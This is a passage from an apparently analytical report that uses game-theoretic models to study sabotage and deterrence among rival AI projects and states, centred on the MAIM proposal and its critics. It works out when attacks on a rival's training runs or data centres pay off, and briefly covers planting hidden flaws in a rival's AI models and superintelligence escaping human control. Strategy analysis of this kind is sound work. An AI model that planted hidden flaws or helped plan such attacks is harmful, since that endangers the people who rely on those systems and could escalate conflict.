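Players who start level therefore do nothing in the first round, even though work is free. Suppose the prize is 100 and each act of sabotage costs 5. If everyone waits, each player expects 28.3. A player that works while the others wait takes a one-step lead and ends up with nothing. If it also attacks a rival, it still expects only 23.3. If sabotage were impossible, all three would work in both rounds.

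The model has another equilibrium in which all three players work from the start, because they expect the final-round attacks to be less concentrated on a leader. Gürtler and Münster consider this less plausible, since the player in front is the obvious target. They also show that with any larger number of players and rounds, nobody works or sabotages until the last round, as long as no one can build an insurmountable lead before then.

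Early sabotage can target the weakest player, the opposite of what static models usually predict. If two players start one step ahead of a third, they try to eliminate it because it could later profit from their rivalry. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, each leader attacks the underdog about 90% of the time in the first round, while the underdog attacks each leader about 8% of the time.

Gürtler and Münster (2013), in *Rational self-sabotage*, assume that being attacked also hurts the victim directly. Players then help their rivals early on, or even damage their own output, to avoid being the leader whom everyone attacks at the end. They treat the extra harm as psychological, but for an AI project it could be deaths among its staff or the cost of rebuilding a site.

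AI companies don't wait for the last round, which may be because their situation differs from the model's assumptions. The model has one prize, awarded at the end, whereas a company that releases a better AI model earns revenue straight away. The model also rules out a decisive lead in the first round. If one round's work could move a player three steps ahead, doing nothing would no longer be an equilibrium, because anyone who worked would be safe. Finally, the result needs at least three players. With two, each has only one possible target, so getting ahead attracts no extra attackers, and both players work and sabotage in both rounds. A race that only the United States and China could win would be closer to the two-player case.

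### Hiding who is ahead

Rivals can single out the leader for sabotage only if they know who is leading. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) tested whether an organiser could help by keeping interim results secret. Participants in their three-person contests worked less at the beginning because they expected to be attacked if they took the lead. Concealing the results increased early effort.

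Suppose one player in the two-round model works in the first round while the others wait. If nobody can see the positions, each player attacks a rival at random in the final round, and the player with the one-step lead wins 62.5% of the time. That player would always lose if the lead were visible.

Secrecy is harder to keep in practice. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that contests often announce the winners of early rounds, so everyone knows whom to attack later. They suggest occasionally bringing in new contestants of unknown ability. An organiser may also be tempted to reveal interim results. Gürtler and Harbring find that an organiser who can't commit to a policy in advance reveals them when the contestants are close together. Contestants who understand this would infer from silence that someone is well ahead, though not necessarily who. Laboratory data gave Gürtler and Harbring's model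 some support.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports these theories less well. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* looks at professional teams that had clear incentives and knew the score after the first stage. Theory predicted that a lead would change how hard teams tried, that leaders would sabotage rivals to protect their position, and that trailing teams would take more risks. The study found none of these effects. It didn't test whether several rivals combine against a leader, but it is a reason not to assume that firms or states respond to every change in position as the models predict.

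### Concealed progress and the timing of attacks

No organiser decides what AI projects reveal, so each project decides for itself. A developer can hide its progress by delaying releases, though it then gives up sales and may find it harder to attract investors and staff. When there are several competitors, hiding progress can prevent them from identifying the leader. Hiding progress may help even against a single rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a two-player model by Ishida in which very able players who reveal their ability early suffer more sabotage later.

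Concealment can also attract an attack that openness would have prevented. In the earlier race, with even odds on each step and a prize of 100, a trailing project needs two steps and has one chance to set the leader back by one. The attack is worth 25 if the leader needs one more step and 18.75 if it needs two. If the trailing project thinks both are equally likely, it values the attack at 21.9. It would then pay 20 to attack a leader that needs two steps, which it would not do if it knew the leader's position.

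If the attack costs 23, secrecy protects a leader that is close to finishing, because the rival would have attacked had it known how close the leader was. Secrecy harms a leader that still needs two steps if the attack costs 20, because the rival would have left it alone had it known this. A project that is further from success than its rivals fear would then do better to prove it, if it could do so without revealing how to attack it.

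Secrecy also affects when an attack comes. Suppose two projects each need two steps to win a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to complete the next step. One of them can attack once, at a cost of 10, to permanently add a step to what its rival needs. Attacking now gives it a 68.75% chance of winning and a payoff of 58.75. If it can see its rival's progress, it can instead wait until the rival needs only one more step. Its chance of winning stays the same, because the rival must still complete the extra step to win. But a quarter of the time it will complete the next two steps itself and never need the attack, so waiting saves 2.5 on average and raises its payoff to 61.25.

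This argument favours an attack just before a threshold, such as the start of a decisive training run. An attack afterwards may come too late if the winner can copy its model widely or use it to improve its defences. Waiting makes sense only if the attacker can tell when the threshold is near. In the example, the attacker should strike immediately if it thinks there is more than a 22% chance of missing that moment. A leader that hides its progress could therefore prompt an earlier attack.

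### Measuring a delay against the lead

A delay's effect on the outcome depends mainly on how long it is compared with the gap between the projects. If nothing about the race were uncertain, a six-month delay to the leader would make it lose if its lead were five months, but not if its lead were nine. With uncertainty, the leader's chance of winning falls more gradually as the delay grows relative to its lead.

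Suppose the gap between the two projects' finishing dates is normally distributed, with the laggard expected to finish nine months after the leader and a standard deviation of 12 months. The laggard then has a 22.7% chance of finishing first, and delaying the leader by six months raises this to 40.1%. If the laggard is three years behind, the same delay raises its chance from 0.1% to 0.6%. With a prize of 100, the attack is worth 17.5 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second. The gaps of nine months and three years roughly match the conflicting estimates of Russia's lag quoted earlier.

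Even extensive damage may delay the leader by less than its lead. In Gan's model, for example, halving research computing power causes a four-month delay, which wouldn't be enough for a laggard nine months behind to catch up.

### When AI speeds up its own research

If AI can do AI research, each completed step may make the next one faster. Suppose the project that is ahead wins the next step two thirds of the time, and each project wins it half the time when they are level. The table compares the value of setting a rival back one step when the prize is 100.

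| Steps each side needs | Value if the odds are always even | Value if the leader is faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

When the leader moves faster than its rival, sabotage is more valuable at every stage, and the increase is largest at the beginning. An early attack sets the rival back a step and also gives the saboteur the lead and the speed that comes with it.

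This can reverse the advice to wait. In the earlier example, with two steps left for each side and an attack costing 10, the payoff is now 69.6 for attacking immediately and 65.6 for waiting. Waiting still saves the attacker money if it never needs to strike, but it also lets the rival get ahead and speed up.

However, faster research makes only some kinds of early delay more valuable. If a project stops completely for three months and then resumes where it left off, it finishes three months late whenever the stoppage happens. The timing matters more when an attack destroys something the project has built. Suppose successive steps take 12, 6 and 3 months because each makes the next one faster. Having to repeat the first step before going on would delay the project by a year, while repeating the third with the tools it has since developed would delay it by three months.

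The same is true of research capacity that doubles every six months. Destroying 50 units when a project has 100 sets it back six months. Destroying 50 when it has 400 sets it back just over one month, so an attacker that waits until then would need to destroy 200 units to cause the same six-month delay.

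## Deriving when a threat of sabotage deters

A player can use sabotage to damage a rival's project, or threaten sabotage to make the rival hold back. If the threat works, the player never has to attack. Secrecy helps a player damage the project but makes it harder to deter the rival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, presents sabotage as a threat of this kind. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would probably threaten to sabotage a dangerous rival project anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. Whether the threat would deter depends on three conditions, which a modeller can derive from each side's payoffs.

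### Making a bid unprofitable

Suppose a state is considering a bid for a dominant lead in AI. It gets W if the bid succeeds, R if it holds back and M if a rival sabotages the bid. Let p be the chance that the rival detects the bid, responds and stops it. The bid is then worth (1 − p)W + pM, so the state does at least as well by holding back if

p ≥ (W − R)/(W − M)

Under the compliance condition, a state holds back only if a bid is worth no more to it than holding back. If a successful bid is worth 100, holding back 40 and a stopped bid 0, the probability p that the rival stops the bid must be at least 60%. A rival that detects 80% of bids and whose attacks work 70% of the time stops only 56% of bids, even if it always responds. The bid is then worth 44, more than the 40 from holding back, so the state goes ahead.

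Raising detection to 90% would be enough, because the rival would then stop 63% of bids. Allowing a second attempt without raising detection would also be enough. If each attack independently has a 70% chance of working, at least one of two works 91% of the time, and the rival stops 73% of bids. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage among the open questions about such a regime. It also points out that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor, such as training a model that reaches a given level of cyber ability. Without them, a state might not know what counts as a bid.

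The value of a sabotaged bid, M, matters just as much. A project with good backups may lose only time, so M could be above zero. If M is 30, the rival has to sabotage 86% of bids to deter the state. If M is more than 40, even certain sabotage won't work, because the state does better with a sabotaged bid than with restraint.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail, as when a rival threatens to disable a state's AI project. Deterrence by punishment threatens the state with other harm even if the project succeeds, such as sanctions or an attack on something else it values.

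Sabotage and punishment can work together. Suppose the rival also imposes a punishment of F on every bid it detects. With 80% detection, the bid's value falls from 44 to 44 − 0.8F, so a punishment of 5 is enough to deter it. Without sabotage, the punishment would have to be 75. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* gives a general version of the condition, in which a coalition deters an attack if its chance of responding is at least B/(B + C). In the AI example, B is the 60 a successful bid gains over restraint, and C is the 40 a failed bid loses. Raising C to 100 would lower the required chance from 60% to 37.5%.

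Punishment is a weaker deterrent in a race for dominance because the winner may be able to prevent it. If the rival can punish only the bids it has stopped, punishment alone deters nothing, and F has to be just over 7 for punishment and sabotage together to deter a bid.

Hardening is also a form of denial, since it makes attacks on the project likely to fail. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this in financial cyber defence. In its model, prevention blocks attacks and also gives the attacker less reason to invest in its own capability. That investment falls by 98%, from 4.0 to 0.07, as prevention rises. An amount of prevention that would cut harm to 37% of its original level by blocking attacks alone cuts it to 14% once the attacker's response is included.

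### Making the threat believable and restraint safe

The threat is credible only if the rival would prefer attacking to backing down after it detects a bid. If stopping the bid is worth 40 to the rival and attacks work 70% of the time, the expected gain from attacking is 28. The cost of attacking, K, which includes any retaliation, must therefore be below 28. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible.

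If K is too low, the rival may attack a state that has complied. Suppose 30% of states that seem to be holding back are secretly making a bid. Attacking one of them has an expected gain of 30% of 28, or 8.4. The reassurance condition is that K must exceed this amount. In general, if stopping a bid is worth G, attacks work with probability m and apparent restraint is false with probability f, K has to satisfy

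f × m × G < K < m × G

Here K has to be between 8.4 and 28. A state might have two kinds of attack, neither of which falls within its range. Suppose cyber sabotage costs 3 and works 40% of the time, while a missile strike costs 40 and works 90% of the time. Cyber sabotage is worth using even against a rival that seems restrained, because its expected gain is 4.8. The missile strike isn't worth using even when a rival is certainly making a bid, because its expected gain is only 36. The state would therefore use cyber sabotage against every rival, and no rival would believe its threats of missile strikes.

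Attacking rivals that hold back also makes restraint less attractive to them. If a rival that holds back has a 25% chance of suffering an attack that leaves it with nothing, restraint is worth 30 to it instead of 40. The attacker then has to stop 70% of bids instead of 60% to deter them.

A state can make its threat more believable by creating a penalty for backing down, for example by committing itself in public. If the penalty is 10, the upper limit on K rises from 28 to 38. But *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that the ability to create larger penalties can harm the defender. It proposes that a state commit in advance to how it will spend resources to signal its resolve, while remaining free to fight or back down. In its model, this can improve the defender's payoff and make war less likely.

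### What moves the range

The next table shows how intelligence, hardening and stakes affect all three conditions, assuming that the rival always responds to a bid it detects. Better intelligence raises the chance of detecting a bid from 80% to 95%. If states bid as often as before, it also lowers the share of apparent restraint that is false from 30% to about 10%. Hardening cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 70% to 40%. Higher stakes raise the value of winning from 100 to 200 and the value of stopping a bid from 40 to 100.

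| Case | Bids stopped | Share needed for compliance | Range for K | Result if K is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 56% | 60% | 8.4 to 28 | Threat is credible but too weak |
| Better intelligence | 66.5% | 60% | 2.8 to 28 | All three conditions hold |
| More hardening | 32% | 60% | 4.8 to 16 | Threat isn't credible |
| Higher stakes | 56% | 80% | 21 to 70 | Rival attacks restrained projects too |

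Higher stakes make the threat more credible, but they also make a bid more tempting and restraint less safe. A warning that AI will soon decide the balance of power could therefore weaken deterrence even if it leads both sides to take the threat seriously.

Hardening can also change which attacks are available. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a dangerously unstable arrangement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says security must be strong enough to stop AI systems spreading to non-state actors, but weak enough for states to observe and sabotage one another's projects. A developer that hardened its project against criminals could unintentionally weaken deterrence by making the project too secure for rival states to observe or sabotage.

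Better intelligence doesn't always widen the range, because the upper limit assumes that the attacker is certain the bid is real. If only 60% of apparent bids are real, the limit falls from 28 to 16.8. More surveillance could therefore make the threat less credible if it mainly produced false alarms.

### Suspicion as part of the game

The 30% chance that apparent restraint is false depends on how often states bid. With 80% detection, it implies that about 68% of states bid. If only 10% did, the chance would be about 2%, and the lower limit on K would fall from 8.4 to 0.6.

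*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this relationship between a state that can secretly arm and a rival that can attack first. Its conditions closely resemble the three above. Arming has to benefit the state if nobody stops it, a preventive war has to be worthwhile for the rival, and detection has to be likely enough to discourage secret arming.

Suppose arming costs 10 and shifts 40 from the rival to the state, while a preventive war destroys 20. The state doesn't arm if the rival detects at least 75% of attempts, because it would escape detection too rarely to gain from arming. Below that level, both sides randomise. If the rival detects 50% of attempts, the state arms two thirds of the time, and the rival attacks half the time when it sees no evidence of arming. War occurs two thirds of the time, and a quarter of those wars are against a state that didn't arm.

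At 70% detection, only 6% of wars are mistaken, but war still occurs 62% of the time. At 75%, arming and war both disappear. A modest improvement in intelligence could therefore prevent war near the threshold but change very little elsewhere. Debs and Monteiro find that with complete transparency, the threat of preventive war keeps the peace. AI projects may be harder to judge than their example suggests, because the rival has to recognise a bid among many large training runs, and in practice the signal could also give false alarms.

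### Promising not to use an advantage

A leading state could also lower G, the value to the rival of stopping a bid, by convincing the rival that the leader's victory wouldn't threaten its survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this and find two main difficulties. An incentive that restrains the United States today may be trivial after AI has made it far more powerful. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or dominance becomes tempting once it is within reach.

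Making a sacrifice now doesn't distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 30 to a state that would respect its rivals and 80 to one that plans to dominate them. The second state would make any sacrifice that the first would. A public promise adds a penalty for breaking it later, but a state that has become dominant may no longer care about its reputation. Building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries would be more convincing, though the rival would still have to verify the systems it knew about and rule out secret ones.

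Patell and Guest are more optimistic if the rival is uncertain about the threat. Suppose domination would cost the rival 320, and it sees a 50% chance each that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will obtain it, and that the United States will use it aggressively. Stopping the project is then worth 40 to the rival. If restraint measures cut the chance of aggressive use to 25%, stopping the project is worth 20, and the range for K falls from 8.4–28 to 4.2–14. A rival whose attack costs 6 would no longer attack an apparently restrained project, although it would still respond to a bid.

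### Root's games of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by sabotaging whatever the other does. The table illustrates this game with invented payoffs.

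| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Sabotage | 80 | 30 |

Root then adds "wonder weapons", which an AI breakthrough might make possible, and finds that they increase instability. In the table, they might raise the payoff from sabotaging a restrained rival from 80 to 200, because the saboteur would be more likely to obtain the weapons first.

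Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation possible, because each side can punish a violation in later rounds. If both sides would respond to one violation by sabotaging forever, holding back is worthwhile in the original example when the chance of another round is at least 40%. With the 200 payoff, the chance must be at least 82%. Root, however, finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. This is plausible if a breakthrough could end the game, because a player that expects to lose its chance to punish has less reason to wait.

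Debs and Monteiro's repeated model suggests another obstacle. A state may demand concessions in return for not arming, but the more its rival must concede, the more attractive preventive war becomes to the rival. So a peaceful bargain can fail even if both sides care a great deal about the future.

When states can strike first, a state may strike because it fears its rival will, even if it has no desire to win the race. Suppose a state gets 60 if neither side strikes, 50 if it strikes alone, 30 if both strike and 10 if only its rival does. It prefers peace, but it should strike if it thinks the chance of a rival strike is above one third. If being the only victim is worth −40 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 12.5%. Adding preemptive strikes to Root's model also makes it less stable.

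In Root's last extension, the dangers of AI misuse, accidents and proliferation accumulate, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose that sabotage by either or both players increases those dangers and so lowers each player's payoff in the original table by 25. Sabotaging a restrained rival then yields 55, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But if the rival sabotages, sabotaging too yields 5, while holding back yields −15. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are therefore both equilibria, whereas only mutual sabotage was one before.

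A penalty of 25 that fell only on the saboteur would make holding back better whatever the rival did, because sabotage would then be worth 55 against a restrained rival and 5 against a saboteur. Mutual sabotage in the first game therefore depends on a saboteur losing little by attacking, even after retaliation. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state, which is the opposite of the result in Root's first game. Game theory alone can't settle the disagreement, because either result can follow, depending on the payoffs chosen.

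### The missing second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. A state that can retaliate can wait rather than strike first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks this protection because the winner would dominate the loser completely.

His model has two states that choose when to deploy AGI. Deploying first reduces a state's payoff by I, and its system is safe with probability π. A safe system adds V to that state's payoff and almost nothing to the other's, while an unsafe one reduces each state's payoff by D. In an illustrative case, I is 10, π is 50% and D is 200. The state that deploys then has an expected payoff of 0.5V − 110. The state that lets its rival deploy has an expected payoff of −100, because it suffers the same loss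 if the system is unsafe.

Deploying first is therefore better than coming second once V exceeds 20, but its expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where each state would deploy even though it expects a loss. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* likewise argues that Washington and Beijing may each consider the technology unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more.

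In Tan's nuclear comparison, a state that waits stays safe and gets a payoff of zero. With the same numbers, a first strike with a 50% chance of destroying the other side's arsenal is worthwhile only if V exceeds 220, and one with a 10% chance only if V exceeds 1,900. Doubling D would raise both thresholds, so the prospect of a worse war deters a first strike more strongly.

The AI race gets worse when states believe their own projects are safer than their rivals'. Suppose each state thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Each would then rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it expects that doing so would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

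In the model, a penalty that falls only on the deployer restores caution. Tan finds that a penalty of twice D for an unsafe deployment would make a state wait as long as a planner who cared about both sides. In the example, that penalty is 400, and V would have to exceed 420. He accepts that nobody could post collateral for a global catastrophe, though a smaller penalty would still help.

### Testing the case against waiting

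Tan's players can't sabotage each other, and each assumes that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* instead models the choice before a race begins. According to Tan's summary of that paper, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an AI catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models differ mainly in whether a state that waits can expect its rival to wait too.

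A threat of sabotage could provide that expectation. Let h be the chance that the rival either holds back or fails because of sabotage when a state waits. If the state's own deployment would go ahead, it should deploy only if

V > (I + h(1 − π)D)/π

With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 20 if h is zero, 120 if h is 50% and 220 if h is 100%. The cost of catastrophe matters again once waiting has some chance of preventing it. Sabotage can therefore partly substitute for a second strike, but it has to stop the rival before deployment, while a surviving nuclear force can retaliate after an attack.

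The loser may also keep its nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise them before their owner noticed and intervened. In Tan's model, the threshold for deploying first would rise from 20 to 33 if the loser kept 20% of the prize, and to 100 if it kept 40%. Nuclear weapons might protect a country's survival without preserving its share of the economic gains, so their effect depends on what each state most fears losing.

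Time matters for both kinds of deterrent. IAPS expects China to notice an American lead if AI takes months or years to become decisive, but warns that an algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unprepared. Tan's analysis of monitoring suggests that proof early in the race that a rival can't deploy soon lets a state concentrate on safety, but proof near the end that the rival is almost ready could make the state rush out its own unsafe system. Intelligence good enough to support a threat of sabotage could therefore provoke that rush if the state doubted that its sabotage would work.

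## Judging whether threatened sabotage would deter the United States and China

Whether the conditions for deterrence are met depends on quantities such as how likely a rival would be to notice a bid and how likely an attack would be to stop it. Nobody has reliable estimates of these for the United States and China, so much of the debate about MAIM is over what they might be.

### What MAIM proposes

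Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a bid for AI dominance threatens a rival's survival whether it succeeds or goes wrong. A state with a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could overpower everyone else if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project rather than wait. The authors consider sabotage relatively easy, so they conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

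*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, makes the weaker claim that MAIM will become the default. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI, asks why no threats or sabotage beyond export controls are visible yet. Covert sabotage could have gone unnoticed, but a threat can deter a government only if that government knows about it.

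The escalation ladder from espionage to wider hostilities also includes open cyberattacks, which come between covert sabotage and physical attacks on data centres. According to MIRI, moving up the ladder gradually gives the other side several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. If covert sabotage and open cyberattacks each had an independent 30% chance of ending a bid, about half of all disputes would end before anyone considered a physical attack.

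Hendrycks and Khoja also summarise MAIM's proposed measures for making this behaviour more predictable. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, tie their threats to specific security interests and keep discussing which projects they couldn't tolerate. They would avoid hardening their projects so heavily that they appeared to be preparing a bid for dominance. More ambitious versions add inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to last for some years, until states can replace it with one they can verify.

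Critics have often judged MAIM against nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that AI lacks four of them, including clear red lines and visible attacks, and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. That is a good answer to the objection that a state's means of retaliation might not survive a first strike. It doesn't answer the objections about visibility and red lines, because a state that attacks first needs to know what it is attacking and why.

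### Seeing a dangerous project in time

A rival has to notice a bid, understand it, decide what to do and act before the bidder gains a decisive lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "breakout time" for how long the bidder needs to gain that lead. If a bid takes six months from the first visible sign, and the rival needs three months to recognise it, two to decide and two to disrupt it, the attack comes a month too late.

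Inspections that let the rival recognize the bid in one month would leave it a month to spare. Dismantling a quarter of the bidder's computing power would do the same if progress were proportional to computing power, because the bid would then take eight months. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests both kinds of measure and points to precedents. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over one another's territory to check on military activity, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led countries to destroy existing warships.

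Large training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, which makes them fairly easy to find. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change if a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough to produce a dangerous capability. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might spread its work over many sites or conceal a data centre. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

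Finding a data centre is also easier than finding out what its chips are doing. From outside, thousands of AI systems doing research could look much like thousands serving customers. MIRI points out that developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model can do, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from intercepted messages and informants.

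Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and need little encouragement to do more, and that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. They add that most projections allow months to years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI considers it plausible that the process would be too quick for that. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack arrived could block it. A state that moved fast enough could therefore ignore the threat.

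IAPS also points out that if AI improves too slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM therefore needs progress fast enough to create such a lead, but not so sudden that it surprises China.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, so critics shouldn't blame it on MAIM. Governments would be nervous without MAIM too, but a government that has promised to attack when it sees a rival's bid for superintelligence is under more pressure to act on a mistaken report. Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

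Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. States may be able to solve this by starting with what they can see without permission, such as the construction of very large data centres, and negotiating closer inspection from there.

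### Agreeing where the line is

MIRI's checklist for deterrence requires a red line that rivals can monitor. Both sides must also understand where the line is, and a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help.

MIRI objects that this is about the latest possible moment to react. The moment is also hard to identify, because AI takes over research gradually. A state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. For example, fourteen successive improvements of 5% would almost double a capability.

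Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

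If each of the same fourteen steps carries a 3% chance of provoking sabotage, a state that takes all fourteen has a 35% chance of provoking it. To reach the 60% needed in the earlier example of a bid, each step would have to carry a 6.3% chance. But a state making ordinary commercial progress takes many of the same steps and would run the same risk with each one. Unless the two sides can tell a bid from ordinary progress, ambiguity that deters bids also makes normal research dangerous.

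Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to clarify where the line is and, if those fail, early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with another of their replies, that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution because the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who carries it out. As Stuxnet showed, a victim may blame faulty parts and not realize it is being warned, so a state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to give up much of its secrecy.

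MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research, and a rival would have much longer to respond after the line was crossed. But an earlier line would also stop a great deal of useful AI. MIRI accepts this because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM is meant to let states go on competing below the line. A government that expects large economic gains from AI would be much less likely to accept MIRI's line.

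### Causing enough delay

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. A developer that notices interference with training can restore the last good copy of its model. An attack on hardware would have to reach many different machines, run by different organisations, before someone cut the power. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

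If research speed depends on the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, destroying 11% of a project's chips slows research by only 6%. Destroying half slows it by 29%, and an attacker would have to destroy three quarters to halve the speed of research. Rehman and colleagues think neither country could do that much damage, since neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

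Hendrycks and Khoja consider different targets. They argue that frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If a bid depended on one giant cluster, an attacker wouldn't need to hit hundreds of sites. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether each computing site is essential or the sites can replace one another, a distinction that made a large difference in the models of hardening. The answer is changing as companies build, and a country whose projects ran on several large campuses would be harder to stop than one with a single campus.

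Knowledge is even harder to destroy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the size of the cluster needed for a given capability, so deterrence could slow progress but probably not halt it for good. They also note that states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime.

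Sabotage might have a larger effect by making a state distrust its own AI. IAPS suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The models might work well in most respects, but the armed forces would hesitate to rely on them, and a decisive advantage would have to come from military use. A false claim would become less convincing each time investigators checked a model and found nothing.

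Evidence from games supports the sceptics. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited. If sabotage halved both sides' speed, a six-month lead would become a one-year lead. The leader would still be ahead, but the other side would have longer to notice and respond to a bid.

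Even sabotage that always works might not deter. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. In the formula for compliance, restraint is then worth the same as a sabotaged bid, and a state would hold back only if it were certain that the rival would stop it. The objection is strongest if restraint means abandoning AI. If a state that avoids recursion can keep its data centres and sell ordinary AI services, restraint is worth much more than a wrecked programme, so the state has something to lose by making a bid.

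Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to carry on. The state would have to divert money from research to defence, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are benefits of delaying a rival and learning about it, and they don't show that the threat would deter a determined rival.

### Accepting the risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a rival could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

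Suppose China's leaders would count American dominance as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 2,000. An attack that cut the chance of dominance by 30 percentage points would reduce their expected loss by 30, so they should accept it only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 1.5 points. If the attack would merely delay the Americans, and cut the chance of dominance by 10 points, the limit would be 0.5 points. Doubts about how much a delay would achieve are therefore also reasons to doubt that China would attack. The methods most certain to work don't solve this problem, because they are also the most likely to start a nuclear war. IAPS thinks that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, but no leader could expect the conflict to stop there.

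Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change. Most people now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Once governments understand what superintelligence could do, they may come to see pursuing it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The drone strikes of 2026 on data centres in the Gulf and Russia show that warring parties will attack such sites. They provide little evidence about attacks in peacetime or between two nuclear powers. According to Barnett and Scher, most historical sabotage of this kind also took place in wartime.

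Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Disrupting chip supplies in the game slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations less stable. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the game probably exaggerates leaders' willingness to fight. It is better evidence that players in these roles think of attacking.

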